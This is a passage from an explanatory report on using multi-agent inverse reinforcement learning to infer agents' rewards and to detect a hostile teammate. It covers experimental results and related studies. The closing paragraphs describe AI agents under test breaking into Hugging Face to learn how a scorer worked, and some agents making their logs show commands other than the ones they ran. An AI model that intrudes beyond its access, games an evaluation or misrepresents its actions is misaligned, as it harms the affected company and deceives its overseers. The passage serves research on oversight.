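Here Φ is a list of features that a neural network learns for all agents together, and w_i contains agent i's own weights. For each action, the method estimates the discounted total of each feature that follows, averaged over what the other agents usually do. The action's value is the sum of these totals weighted by w_i. Training raises the values of recorded actions above those of alternatives and keeps the totals consistent from one step to the next.

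Zhang and colleagues claim only that the resulting rewards are compatible with the behaviour, not that they are the true ones, and they cite Freihaut and Ramponi's work as the reason. An observer with a suspect teammate therefore gets one reward from the feasible set.

They tested the method on three simulated games with two agents each. The table shows Pearson correlations between true and recovered rewards when agents choose from a fixed list of actions. In the first column, the agents cooperate to cover two landmarks. In the next two columns, one agent tries to reach a landmark and an opponent tries to keep it away. The last column is for the Gems game that Haynam and colleagues used.

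| | Cooperating agents | Agent seeking the landmark | Its opponent | Gems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MA-UITD** | 0.940 | 0.854 | 0.564 | 0.711 |
| **MA-AIRL** | 0.641 | 0.581 | 0.178 | 0.230 |
| **MAMQL** | −0.140 | −0.003 | 0.081 | 0.142 |

MA-UITD and MA-AIRL both recovered rewards least accurately for the opponent, the only agent here whose role is to work against another. When the agents could move continuously, MA-UITD's correlation was 0.339 for the opponent and 0.717 for the agent seeking the landmark. The copied opponent also earned an average of −2.29, compared with −0.06 for the original.

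Zhang and colleagues didn't report the correlation between the opponent's recovered reward and the other agent's goal, and as with keep-away, the published figures are consistent with a wide range of values. For example, if the two agents' true rewards had a correlation of −0.8 in the continuous game, the unreported correlation could be anywhere between about −0.84 and +0.29.

The cooperating agents in MAMQL's test shared one reward, so their true reward was the team objective, but the recovered rewards were slightly anti-correlated with it. An observer who treated every negative correlation as hostility would have wrongly concluded that both agents were hostile. The comparison used raw rewards, so harmless shaping might explain part of the discrepancy, but it can't explain all of it because MAMQL also copied the agents' behaviour poorly, earning −28.1 compared with −21.6 for the originals.

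Half of the gems that the recorded agents collected were purple ones, which require cooperation. Agents trained with MA-AIRL collected no purple gems, while purple gems made up 45% of those collected by agents trained with MA-UITD.

The researchers then applied MA-UITD to five pairs of mice. The mice in a pair earned a reward only if they went to the same zone, and one became the leader and the other the follower. The recovered rewards depended mainly on the mouse's own position for leaders, but rose sharply near the partner for followers. At one short distance, the difference between leaders and followers was statistically significant (p = 0.026).

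Nobody knows a mouse's true reward, so the researchers couldn't check these results against it. The task gave neither animal a reason to oppose the other. To keep the problem manageable, the researchers let the reward depend only on the animals' positions and the distance between them. They could therefore recover the same reward for a follower that likes company and for one that has learned that it benefits from being together. Zhang and colleagues warn that in situations the recorded data doesn't cover, the estimates depend largely on the penalties and the type of network the analyst chose.

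### Has anyone tested reward inference on a hostile teammate?

A direct test would be to put a compromised or malicious member in a team and check whether IRL identifies it. A single arXiv query found no completed experiment of this kind, but one may exist, since the search didn't cover other databases or the news.

The closest match was an example in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), in which agents move around a field of sensors. Malicious agents try to avoid detection, and their utility depends on their own and one another's distances from the sensors. Harmless agents choose their positions at random. The observer varies the penalty for moving away from the sensors and checks whether the agents' responses are consistent with maximising some set of utility functions. If they are, the observer concludes that the agents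 are cooperating maliciously.

Varying the conditions is a good idea for the same reason as varying the partner's policy. But the example works because only the malicious agents have goals. Loyal members of a real team also pursue goals and coordinate, so they could be flagged too.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled an agent that hides its aim, using a zero-sum Markov game in which only one player knows the true objective. The other player has to infer the objective while allowing for the possibility that its opponent is deliberately masking it. They tested the model in a simulated cybersecurity setting. The model addresses the problem of a teammate who hides its real goal, but the less informed player knows from the start that it faces an opponent, which an observer of a team would have to find out.

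A second, equally narrow arXiv query for IRL on language-model agents since 2025 found no test on a group of them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reviews IRL in post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) presents IRL as a possible way to examine the reward functions used in post-training, which are hard to interpret directly. Applying the multi-agent methods to language-model agents would also require a workable list of alternative actions, which is difficult to make when an action can be any message or command. However, these agents often write out their reasoning, which gives investigators evidence besides actions.

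Investigators relied on such reasoning after July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. It had over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted and about 1,300 transcripts with their raw reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, explains in a summary with the same title that the team used this raw reasoning to determine why agents joined the attack. IRL could hardly have separated the two motives from the intrusion alone, because either could lead an agent to search the same company's data. The agents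 had already found a way to produce the required answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. An observer who assumed that they understood the scoring would see no benefit in the intrusion and might even infer that they valued attacking for its own sake. The written evidence was also flawed, because some activity was missing and the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools that were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had in places made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. METR saw only small-scale cases of this, but such entries would also mislead an observer who relied on actions.
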